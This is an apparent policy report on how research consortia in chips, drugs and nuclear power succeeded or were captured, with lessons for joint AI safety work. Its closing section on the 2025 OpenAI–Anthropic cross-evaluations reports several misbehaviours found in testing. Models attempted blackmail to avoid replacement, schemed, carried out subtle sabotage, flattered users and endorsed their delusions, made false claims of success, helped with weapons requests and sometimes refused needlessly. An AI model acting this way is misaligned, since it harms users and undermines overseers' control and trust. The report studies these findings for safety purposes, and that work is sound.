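In 398 replies to a survey by Sakakibara, managers who had taken part in the consortia named researcher training and a greater awareness of research as the main benefits. They did not think the consortia had been critical to their competitive position.

Some of the gains may also be specific to Japan. Large Japanese companies hired for life and researchers rarely moved to a competitor, so a consortium was one of the few ways for knowledge to travel between firms. American researchers took much of that knowledge with them when they changed jobs. AI researchers often move between labs, so a consortium would add less to what the labs already learn from one another. But Sakakibara and Branstetter later found similar patterns in consortia sponsored by the US Department of Commerce, including larger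 gains where members' technologies were close.

Firms from different industries can also make good partners. Sakakibara tested a model in which members from diverse industries share more and put more effort into research to learn from each other, and data on 267 Japanese firms over 13 years supported it. This is consistent with the finding on similar technology, because two firms can use the same science to make different products. A chipmaker and a camera maker, for instance, might both need better lenses.

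### SEMATECH

The United States set up its own chip consortium in response to Japan's. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips, largely because they were better at manufacturing. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that Japanese plants got 98 percent of their silicon wafers through the production line intact, compared with 80 to 90 percent in American plants. They also processed wafers two to three times as fast with the same equipment. A panel advising the Defense Department warned in 1987 that the decline threatened national security.

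In 1987, 14 American chipmakers, among them Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid up to half. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes the rules. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, but no less than $1 million and no more than $15 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical employees at the site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months each. SEMATECH could not design or sell chips, and members could do whatever other research they liked.

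SEMATECH's members originally planned to improve the production process together by running two manufacturing lines, one with memory technology from IBM and the other with a design from AT&T. According to Moore, this went badly. Some members expected to receive the next generation of technology while others expected joint research on manufacturing, and nobody could learn much about manufacturing without running a plant at full volume. A more basic obstacle was that members were reluctant to show each other their production processes, because these were critical to their success in the market, as Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998) report in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*.

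In its second year, SEMATECH began to shift its focus from the chipmakers' processes to the machines they all bought. It tested equipment, worked out what each tool cost to own and run, and paid suppliers to make better ones. It spent less than $30 million on projects with equipment makers in 1989, and $130 million out of $233 million in 1991. No chipmaker had to reveal its process, and all of them needed reliable machines. The suppliers, who competed with one another, then became the ones who feared leaks, so SEMATECH did most of the work at each supplier's site and generally let the supplier keep the intellectual property.

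SEMATECH also relaxed its restrictions on who could use its results. At first, a supplier that developed a machine with its help could not sell the machine to non-members for a year, and members had an exclusive licence to SEMATECH's knowledge for two years. Suppliers and non-members objected strongly to the ban on sales, and SEMATECH suspended it in 1991. It later dropped the exclusive licence too. Members kept the right to order new equipment six to nine months before anyone else.

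SEMATECH lost members because of the change in direction. LSI Logic and Micron withdrew in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that it had abandoned advanced production processes and was giving money to equipment companies. Few smaller firms had ever joined, because the minimum fee was a heavy burden for them and some could not spare their best engineers for a year.

Federal funding for SEMATECH ended in 1996, and the remaining members carried on at their own expense. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how SEMATECH by then led an industry roadmap, a shared timetable of the technologies that chipmakers and suppliers would need for each new generation of chips. Under the roadmap, the interval between generations fell from about three years to two, though stiffer competition also contributed. An AI consortium could unintentionally have the same effect,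 since better shared tools may help every member move faster.

The next big project was the move to 300-millimetre wafers. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size, and their representatives told Ham and colleagues that subsidising the new machines had cost more than early access to them was worth. That experience made sharing easy to accept. The industry expected to spend over $10 billion on new tools this time, ten times as much as before. Thirteen companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan joined a SEMATECH subsidiary to test the tools together, and ten Japanese firms formed a parallel group. The two groups agreed to accept only two systems for carrying wafers, down from ten in the previous generation.

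### Whether SEMATECH saved research or reduced it

The recovery of American chipmakers after 1987 is weak evidence for SEMATECH, because the dollar fell in the same period, a trade agreement reduced Japanese competition, and demand shifted from memory chips to microprocessors, where American firms were strong. Irwin and Klenow therefore looked for a narrower effect, on members' research spending, and set out two ideas about what a consortium does.

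Under the "commitment" hypothesis, the consortium makes firms pay for research that none would fund alone because the results would leak to rivals. Members' total research spending should rise, by at most the $100 million or so that they paid in. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, firms do together the research that each was already doing separately, so total spending should fall. Irwin and Klenow thought that only commitment could justify a public subsidy, because firms already have an incentive to save money by sharing.

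Irwin and Klenow compared members with non-members from 1970 to 1993, using accounts from 71 companies, six of which had been members. Members' research spending rose from 10.5 percent of sales before SEMATECH to 11.4 percent afterwards, while non-members' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. After allowing for each company's age, earlier spending and lasting characteristics, and for the industry's ups and downs, they found that membership lowered research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percent of sales. A reduction of 1.4 percent of sales was about $300 million in 1991, or 9 percent of what all the companies in the sample would otherwise have spent. They concluded that the evidence favoured sharing.

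Lower spending, however, can mean either that firms have cut duplication or that they are doing less research. Suppose 14 firms each plan to spend $10 million testing the same machine. If they test it once and share the results, they save $130 million and learn just as much. If each firm had instead planned to test a different machine, and they agreed to test only one, they would save the same amount but learn about one machine instead of 14. Their accounts would look the same in both cases. Rivals could even use a joint programme to hold research back, as the US government accused carmakers of doing with pollution controls.

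There is some direct evidence that SEMATECH cut duplication. Irwin and Klenow polled all 14 members. Of the five that replied, two said SEMATECH had let them spend less by making their research more efficient, and three reported no change. Moore recalled that the companies found they were working on much the same problems, which helped them avoid repeated work and dead ends. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales relative to other firms, but this was several times the saving on research, so most of the increase must have had another cause. The productivity figures were too erratic to support any conclusion.

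In 2003, the National Research Council published a reanalysis by Flamm and Wang, *SEMATECH Revisited*. They obtained some of the original data and code but could not reproduce many of the results. The original paper had swapped the labels on two sets of estimates, and in one set it reported a fall of 1.04 percentage points when the correct figure was about 0.01. With the errors fixed, the data for 1970 to 1993 show a fall of 1.5 points if large companies are given more weight, and almost none if all companies are weighted equally. Many of the 71 companies were also poor comparisons. Ten designed chips but didn't make them, and a dozen were not directly involved in making semiconductors.

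Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and five more years of data. Their estimates became less stable, ranging from a rise of 1.2 percentage points to a fall of 6.5, depending on which companies they included and how they weighted them. They judged that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' spending somewhat, but they had little confidence in the model. In a talk in the same volume, Flamm put the effect at about zero.

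They also disputed what a fall in research spending would prove. Firms that commit to joint research may spend less even when spillovers exist, if the spillovers are small, as in the duopoly model. But sharing can also increase research spending. Suppose two firms each need $60 million of preliminary work before they can start a $50 million project that will earn $100 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither begins. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million and makes a $20 million profit, and total research spending rises from nothing to $160 million. Such sharing might also deserve a subsidy, because an invention can be worth more to society than its owner can charge for it. The dispute over spending therefore doesn't settle whether the public got good value.

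Other researchers measured the benefits to members more directly. Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan estimated the rate of return that member companies earned on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. Flamm and Wang point out that this work did not cover the members' own research budgets or the return to society. Intel said it spent about $17 million a year on SEMATECH and saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. John Horrigan found that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the share prices of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, but had little effect on those of members that only made them. Shares in some outside companies also rose slightly, which suggests that the results did leak.

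Flamm and Wang consider the most reliable evidence that SEMATECH was useful to be that its members kept paying after the subsidy stopped, and paid more than before. Companies don't usually keep buying something useless, but this shows only that SEMATECH was worth the money to its members. AI labs might also keep funding a joint safety programme because it improved their image or headed off regulation, so their continued support would be weaker evidence that the research was good.

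### Shared inputs in drug research

Drug companies compete over medicines and protect them with patents, yet they have pooled some earlier-stage research. In 1999 ten of them and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, founded the SNP Consortium. A SNP is a place where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter. A dense map of SNPs lets researchers search for genes that contribute to a disease. Several genomics companies were then compiling private SNP catalogues and planned to charge for access, so each drug company faced paying for a basic tool or building its own.

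The consortium raised about $45 million and hired academic centres to find the SNPs. It put them in a public database and gave its members no early access. It filed patent applications to fix the date of each discovery so that no one else could claim it, but did not intend to enforce any patents. Its goal was to find 300,000 SNPs in two years. In 2001, the consortium and the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all human DNA, published a map of 1.42 million SNPs.

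The Structural Genomics Consortium, which the Wellcome Trust, the drug company GSK and Canadian funders announced in 2003, applied the same approach to proteins. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and chemists can design them better if they know its shape. Scientists at Oxford, Toronto and later Stockholm worked out the shapes of human proteins that matter in disease and released them to everyone at once, without patents. By the mid-2010s they had published more than 1,500 shapes. The consortium also began making chemical probes, molecules that block one protein so that researchers can find out what it does.

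A company that asks for the shape of a particular protein reveals to rivals which diseases it is working on. The consortium therefore let each funder nominate proteins and kept the combined list confidential until the results came out. A neutral host for AI safety research could similarly ask each lab which failures it most wants to understand, and publish only the research that follows.

In both cases the rule against patents kept the results open and left the members no patents to divide, so they avoided the quarrel over ownership that may have led Japanese firms to hold back discoveries. The rule suited the members because the map and the protein shapes were far from being products, and the companies could still patent any drug they developed using the results. The volume of results is well documented, but their effect on medicine is harder to judge. A drug takes ten years or more to develop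 and draws on many sources, and universities or the genomics companies might have produced some of the same data a little later.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. It is a closer parallel to AI safety than the chip and drug consortia because its purpose is to prevent accidents. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

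About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant. They watch crews at work, interview them and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It also collects reports of faults and near misses and sends the lessons to all members. The companies could be open about much of this because power stations in different regions rarely competed for the same customers when INPO began. Frontier labs compete directly, so they would find it harder to accept inspectors on loan from a rival.

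INPO presents its ratings to the chief executives at a closed annual meeting and does not publish them. A chief executive whose plant does badly must face the others, who know that an accident there would hurt them all. Confidentiality encourages staff to admit problems to the inspectors, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the inspectors are too lenient.

Besides embarrassment, operators face financial and legal pressure. Their joint insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers its ratings when setting premiums. American law requires the owners of all other reactors to help pay the damages from a serious accident at any reactor once the first layer of insurance runs out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, can fine a plant or shut it down. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping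 on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years to little effect. After the shutdown, INPO sent the company's directors a scathing account of the management, and the company's top two executives soon left. In his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that its influence relied on the regulator's backing.

American reactors became much more reliable between 1980 and the early 2000s. Their output rose from about 56 percent of the maximum to about 90 percent, and emergency shutdowns became far rarer. Nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO caused, since the regulator also became stricter and competition in electricity markets gave owners a reason to keep plants running. Peer inspection has also missed serious dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO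 nor the government had noticed.

### The conditions these cases share

Some of the features that recur in these cases have much better evidence behind them than others.

| Condition | Where it held | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Members can use one another's results | Japan, SEMATECH, INPO | Fairly strong, because it holds up when Branstetter and Sakakibara compare the same firm in different consortia |
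| The work is some distance from what members sell | Japan's basic research, SEMATECH's equipment projects, both drug consortia | Fairly strong, from the Japanese data and from SEMATECH's failure with production processes |
| Members agree in advance what each pays and who owns the results | SEMATECH, both drug consortia | Moderate, resting on theory and on the delayed patents in Japan |
| The host does not compete with the members | SEMATECH, both drug consortia, INPO | Weak, because failed consortia may have had such hosts too |
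| An outside threat makes cooperation urgent | SEMATECH, the SNP Consortium, INPO | Weak as a general rule, though strong in INPO's case |

Outside money is a less certain requirement. Governments or charities helped fund every case except INPO. A lawyer who chaired the National Research Council's session on SEMATECH doubted that it would have formed without the government, which made companies feel they had to join. SEMATECH continued after the subsidy ended.

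All of this evidence has a selection problem. Governments invite capable firms into consortia, and capable firms get good results anyway. Branstetter and Sakakibara could correct for much of this by comparing each firm with itself and with similar firms outside the consortia, but they could not correct for the choice of topic. Firms decide what to pool, and they tend to offer research that they could not have kept to themselves. Sakakibara found that firms joined consortia more often in industries where competition was weak and inventions were hard to protect. The data therefore contain almost nothing about the topics that firms refused to share.

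In SEMATECH's first two years, its members had money, staff, a government partner and a common rival, but they still would not share the processes that set them apart. An AI consortium with the same advantages could probably get labs to pool testing tools, but success there would be poor evidence that they would also pool their training methods.

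## How research consortia stalled or were captured

SEMATECH's members refused to share their production processes, so the consortium found other work that they were willing to share. Other joint programmes had problems that stayed hidden for decades. Some were captured, meaning that members used the programme for their own interests and against its stated purpose, while others achieved little. Outsiders can struggle to tell the two apart, because a programme that holds research back and one that does it badly both produce few results.

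### Agreements not to outdo one another

In the early 1950s American carmakers learned that their cars caused much of the country's smog. On 1 July 1955 they signed an agreement to share patents on pollution controls and exchange technical data through a committee of their trade association. According to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1973), they also agreed through this committee that no company would publish its development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all the others consented, so a company that was behind could delay the rest.

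Los Angeles County's smog chief, S. Smith Griswold, publicly accused the auto industry of delay in 1964. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that General Motors had developed a connector, costing buyers $5 to $10, that fed unburned gases back into the engine. The government said the companies could have installed it nationwide a year before the 1963 models but agreed to wait. It also said that executives had called exhaust controls for the 1966 models technologically impossible, then fitted them because outside companies had developed similar devices. The carmakers denied the allegations, and Chrysler warned that the suit would discourage the joint research the government wanted.

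No court decided whether the allegations were true. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) recounts that a grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without bringing charges. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled in October 1969 with a consent decree, a court order that the defendants accept without a trial. States and cities seeking damages asked for an admission of liability, but the carmakers refused to settle on those terms. In 1971 a congressman released a Justice Department memo recommending criminal prosecution, according to *1970s polution control efforts*, an online archive from Care for Crash Victims.

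States and cities sued to make the companies refit old cars. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay, but he dismissed the claims in 1973 because antitrust law exists to protect competition, not to clean the air. He did call the results of the joint programme "less than spectacular".

The original decree stopped the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) was more precise. It allowed otherwise lawful joint research but still banned agreements to delay installing the controls. Companies that agreed to restrict publicity about their research had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement.

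The evidence is much stronger in a European case about diesel cars. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen cleaned exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution that breaks down harmful nitrogen oxides. Cleaning more thoroughly takes more fluid, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. From June 2009 to October 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and the distance a car should travel between refills, and told one another how much fluid they expected cars to use. Each could then be confident that its rivals would not compete by cleaning better than the law required. The European Commission concluded that the companies had the technology to exceed the legal requirements, according to its press release, reproduced in IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021).

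Der Spiegel broke the story in July 2017, citing a document that Volkswagen had submitted a year earlier (Fortune, 2017). The magazine described about 200 employees meeting in 60 committees on subjects including brakes and clutches (Lincoln Daily News, *German automakers may have colluded over diesel emissions treatment systems*). Daimler had been the first to report the arrangement to the authorities, so under the European Commission's leniency rules it avoided a fine of about €727 million. Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million.

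All three companies admitted taking part, but the finding was narrow. According to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021), the Commission dropped a charge about filters for petrol cars for lack of evidence and saw no sign that the companies had coordinated the illegal software that cheats emissions tests. The Commission treated the agreement itself as the offence, so it did not have to show that anyone had acted on it. The case therefore proves collusion but does not show how much extra pollution resulted.

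This was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development. BMW complained that the Commission had entered "uncharted legal territory" by calculating the fine in the usual way, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because the case was new. Its competition department also wrote to the companies about eight things they had done together that it saw no reason to investigate further. The letter, published as the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), gives its reasons:

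| What the carmakers did together | Why the department did not object |
|---|---|
| Standardised the opening for filling the AdBlue tank | Any bottle or pump fits any car, with no apparent effect on cleaning |
| Developed software to control the dose | Each company set up the software for its own models |
| Focused joint work on liquid systems | Each remained free to develop and sell other technologies |
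| Wrote requirements for parts | These were minimum requirements that any company could exceed |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could sell one product for all the cars |
| Discussed warnings to refill the tank | Buyers were unlikely to choose a car for its warnings |
| Discussed a network of refilling points | Sharing was acceptable if data on expected demand was anonymous and combined |
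| Prepared a common position on future laws | It was acceptable if limited to influencing legislation |

Most of these left each company free to make a cleaner car than its rivals, while the agreement on tanks took away a reason to do so. AI labs could follow the same principle by agreeing on a minimum set of pre-release tests. An agreement not to test more thoroughly than one another would be more like the one on tanks. The letter gives the department's view rather than a formal decision, so it is a guide to the principle but not a guarantee.

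Companies might want such an agreement because competing on cleaning can leave them all poorer. Suppose better cleaning would cost each of two carmakers €100 million. If only one offers it, that company takes €150 million in profit from its rival and ends up €50 million ahead, so it has a reason to start. The rival then does better to follow, because it loses €100 million by following and €150 million by holding out. Once both offer it, the air is cleaner but each company is €100 million poorer, a loss they could avoid by agreeing to do nothing.

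This is the reverse of the problem that Askell and colleagues described, in which competition leads AI companies to cut back on safety. Which problem applies depends largely on whether customers notice safety and will pay for it. If they don't, an agreed minimum can stop companies from neglecting safety. But a limit on how much companies may do for safety removes the commercial reward for being safer when customers would pay for it. If Anthropic succeeds in getting labs to compete on safety, agreements about how much safety work each will do could become more dangerous.

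### Research steered to protect the product

In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to cancer, the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met in New York and asked a public relations firm for help. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They set up a joint body to fund this research and renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

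The Council was well designed on paper. It gave grants to university scientists, had a board of respected scientists review the applications, and let grantees publish what they found. Much of their work was sound. But a lot of the money went to basic biology, such as how cancers develop or how genes affect disease, which could not settle whether cigarettes were killing people. Meanwhile the companies told the public that the question was still open and pointed to the research they were funding.

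From the mid-1960s, industry lawyers also chose "special projects" that did not go through the scientific board. Some produced evidence or friendly expert witnesses for lawsuits. Several companies had an understanding, which some executives called a gentlemen's agreement, not to do certain biological research on smoking in their own laboratories. In 1970 R.J. Reynolds closed a laboratory that was studying how smoke affected animals and dismissed its scientists.

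When Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists whom the Council for Tobacco Research was funding in 1989, more than 90 percent of those who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious disease. The Council could fund scientists who accepted the danger because it only needed them to be busy with other questions.

Proof came from the companies' own files. In 1994 the press and a researcher in California received documents that a paralegal had copied from Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker. Lawsuits by American states forced the industry to release millions more pages. The Council closed under the 1998 settlements, after spending close to $300 million on grants. In 2006, after a long trial, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking and that the Council had been part of the scheme. An appeals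 court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

A fund can be captured even if every study it pays for is honest. AI labs could jointly fund excellent work on small public models and still leave out research on whether their own products harm users. Delaney and colleagues found that labs already have weak incentives to work on some topics, so a gap in a joint fund would not prove bad intent. It would be more suspicious if the labs cited the fund as evidence that the neglected question was being studied.

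### Membership without sanctions

American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public tended to blame the whole industry for such events. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent.

Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes did not specify results. One required members to keep reducing waste, but a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000)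 tested whether the programme had made members cleaner.

They used emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Large plants and plants in dirty lines of business naturally emit more, so King and Lenox measured

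relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and line of business

and compared how fast members and non-members improved each year. One unit is a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a plant and its prediction.

| Comparison, 1990 to 1996 | Members' yearly improvement relative to non-members | Standard error | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
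| Between companies | −0.045 | 0.014 | Yes |
| Each company with itself over time | −0.070 | 0.040 | No |
| Between plants | −0.021 | 0.008 | Yes |
| Each plant with itself over time | −0.009 | 0.021 | No |

All four estimates are negative, meaning that members improved more slowly than other companies. The clear estimates could be misleading if members differed from other companies in ways the data do not capture. Comparing each company with itself over time accounts for lasting differences, but most members had belonged from the start, so this test relies on the few that joined late or left early. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not helped its members than that it had harmed them.

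King and Lenox also tested whether improvement in total emissions sped up after 1990. When they compared companies, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for companies outside Responsible Care and about 2 points for members. Comparing each plant with its own past gave results more favourable to the programme, with rises of about 19 points for non-members and 11 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it, giving them more reason to clean up. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

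Companies with high emissions for their size and line of business were more likely to be members. Membership gave them some protection, because after an accident they could say they had followed accepted practice. It also made it harder for outsiders to tell clean companies from dirty ones. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses three standard problems of this kind: the worst performers may join to hide their record, members may do less than they promised, and companies may benefit from a better reputation that others worked to earn.

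This can happen without anyone conspiring. The association's leaders may have wanted stronger enforcement, but antitrust law often limits the penalties that a trade association can impose on its members. The nuclear industry's INPO was backed by a regulator, and King and Lenox note that INPO twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member. They concluded that an industry programme may need "informed outsiders" who can measure each company's performance and impose sanctions.

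The chemical industry later moved in that direction. It told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited his research with Lenox for directly helping to improve the programme.

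### Hidden patents in a common standard

Memory chip makers agree on common designs through a standards body called JEDEC, so that computer makers can buy chips from any of them. Rambus, a small Californian company that earns its money by licensing memory technology, filed a broad patent application in 1990. It attended JEDEC meetings as a member from 1992 and formally left in 1996. While a member, it worked on new patent claims to cover features that others were discussing for the common standard, and did not tell them.

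JEDEC adopted standards that included these features, and the industry built its products around them. Around 2000, when changing the design would have been very expensive, Rambus demanded royalties from chipmakers and sued some that refused. This tactic is known as a patent ambush. The other companies learned of it when the demands arrived, and their lawsuits then uncovered internal records.

In 2002 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Rambus of gaining a monopoly by deception. The agency's administrative judge dismissed the case in 2004, but its commissioners overruled him in 2006 and then capped Rambus's royalties. Rambus appealed and won in 2008. The commissioners had found that if JEDEC had known about the patents, it would either have chosen other technology or have made Rambus promise reasonable fees. The appeals court held that the deception harmed competition only if it kept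 JEDEC from choosing other technology, and that the commissioners had not shown that it did. By the court's reasoning, a company that already has a monopoly does not break monopoly law merely by using deception to charge more.

The court also doubted that JEDEC's rules had clearly required Rambus to disclose the patent work. In 2003 another appeals court had overturned a fraud verdict against Rambus for a similar reason, citing "a staggering lack of defining details" in JEDEC's patent policy. Members disagreed about whether the policy covered unfinished applications and how closely a patent had to relate to the standard. In 2009 Rambus agreed with the European Commission to cap some of its royalties, without a finding that it had broken the law.

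Rambus withheld information that other members would have wanted, but American courts did not hold it liable. AI labs have less use for patents, but a lab could gain a similar advantage by, for example, arguing for a common safety test that it knew its unreleased model would pass. Rivals that had helped write the test would then spend months catching up.

### Stalling without bad faith

American computer and chip companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982 because they were worried about Japan's plan to build a new generation of intelligent computers. Bobby Inman, a retired admiral and former head of the National Security Agency, ran it from Austin, Texas. By the mid-1980s, MCC had about 20 members and a budget of more than $60 million a year for work on chip packaging, software, computer-aided chip design and advanced computing. IBM, the industry's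 largest company, did not join.

MCC expected its members to supply many of the researchers. Some members were reluctant to give up their best people for several years and offered weaker candidates, whom Inman often rejected. He hired most of the staff from outside. This probably improved the research, but it left MCC with few people who knew the members' products or had colleagues at those companies waiting for the results.

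Members also paid for programmes separately and had no right to the results of those they did not sponsor. Many members competed with one another, so they had reason to be careful about what they told MCC's researchers. In *R&D Collaboration on Trial* (1994), a history of the consortium, David Gibson and Everett Rogers devote much attention to the difficulty of moving technology from MCC into the companies. Engineers at a member company often had their own projects and saw little reason to adopt someone else's. Turning a prototype into a product also took time and skill that MCC could not supply.

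MCC produced useful work, and some members used it, but it never had the effect on the industry that its founders hoped for. Several members left, the Japanese project ended in 1992 without the breakthrough Americans had feared, and MCC's board voted to close it in 2000.

This is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's findings on absorptive capacity. A member that had sent good engineers to MCC would have had people who could use its results when they returned. SEMATECH arranged for more of these exchanges from the start, but it did not last either. In 2015 Intel, Samsung and TSMC withdrew, and a university in New York absorbed what remained, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis*.

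### Warning signs and rules

An outsider could have seen some sign of trouble in all of these cases except perhaps the Rambus affair, where the main evidence was in private files.

| How it failed | Case | What is established | Sign visible from outside | Rule that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members agree not to outdo one another | American carmakers | Alleged, then settled without a finding | Members all say an improvement is impossible until an outsider achieves it | No company needs the others' consent to publish a result or release a device |
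| Members agree not to outdo one another | German carmakers | Collusion, admitted by all three companies | Rivals' products stop at the legal minimum although better technology exists | Joint standards set minimums only, and members do not exchange product plans |
| Members steer research away from harm | Council for Tobacco Research | Fraud, found at trial | Grants rarely address the question the fund was set up to answer | Independent scientists choose the topics as well as the grantees, with money committed in advance |
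| Members join but do not improve | Responsible Care | Poor performance, with no finding of misconduct | Members grade themselves, and nobody is ever expelled | Outsiders measure and publish each member's results |
| A member hides a private interest | Rambus and JEDEC | Non-disclosure, but liability overturned on appeal | The disclosure policy is vague, or a member will not promise licence terms | Members must disclose relevant patents and applications, and agree terms before the vote |
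| Members do not use the results | MCC | Poor performance | Few staff come from members, and few products use the research | Each member lends good staff and names a team to apply the results |

These signs are reasons to investigate but prove nothing on their own. Rival carmakers may all stop at the legal limit because going further is expensive, without discussing it. A young research fund may support basic science because nobody yet knows how to answer the harder question. Outward behaviour was not enough to settle the German and tobacco cases, which took internal documents or confessions, so a joint AI programme should keep minutes that an outside auditor can read.

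Some of the rules are also hard to apply to AI safety. The American carmakers' ban on publishing without consent looks bad in hindsight, but labs that exchange working attacks on their models have good reason to keep the details private. They could agree to withhold those details for a fixed period while letting every lab announce that a weakness exists and release its own fix. They could also file the agreement with a public authority, as the 1982 judgment required the carmakers to do.

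## Evaluations of model behaviour

Frontier labs share evaluations more openly than their other alignment work. They have tested one another's models, released testing tools and contributed code to a toolkit that the British government created. But a lab willing to share one part of an evaluation may have good reason to keep another private.

### What goes into a test

In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has to write a program that sorts a million numbers in under a millisecond. The job is impossible, and OpenAI checks whether the model claims to have done it anyway.

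To build such a test, a lab first defines the behaviour, in this case what counts as a false claim of success. It then writes test items, the jobs and files that the model receives. Software gives the model its tools, records what it does and passes the record to a grader, which is often another model. The lab also has to find the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the model's best performance, because a badly configured model can fail for reasons unrelated to honesty. Evaluators call this elicitation. The result is a score, such as the share of 100 runs in which the model lied, which the lab can compare with a threshold above which it would delay a release.

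A lab gains little by keeping a definition private. No customer pays for a definition of lying, scores are easier to compare if every lab uses the same one, and publishing it reveals almost nothing about a model. Much the same is true of thresholds and of a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. General testing software costs more to build, but it doesn't make a chatbot more attractive to buyers either.

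Test items are more sensitive because they can show where a lab's models are weak. For one set of test conversations, OpenAI's red-teamers looked for attacks that worked against particular OpenAI models. Test items also become less useful as they spread, because a question measures little once a model has trained on the answer.

A lab has the most to lose by sharing its elicitation methods, because a rival could use them to improve its own product. Sharing evaluation scores can help a lab's sales if the scores are good, or help its competitors if they are bad.

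### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and July 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal alignment tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic left out o3-pro because Anthropic's tools did not work well with it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. All the models were already public, and OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public API. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

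Anthropic automated much of its testing. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents based on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations. Another agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 turns. Researchers also wrote fictional scenarios in which a model had the chance to blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a person medical care.

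| Tested by | Behaviour | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Obeying the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini ahead, but on one major test mostly because of grading errors |
| OpenAI | Answering factual questions without web search | Claude models declined up to 70 percent of questions, while o3 answered far more and made more false claims |
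| OpenAI | Scheming, in 13 scenarios run 100 times each | Almost no difference between the two companies |
| Anthropic | Helping with drug synthesis, bioweapons or terrorism | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini much more willing than o3 or the Claude models |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy | Present in all models, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's delusions |
| Anthropic | Blackmail to avoid replacement | All models tried it when they had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive |
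| Anthropic | Subtle sabotage | Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they were better at long tasks in general |
| Anthropic | Needless refusals in extreme cases | About 4 percent for o3, under 1 percent for Sonnet 4 |

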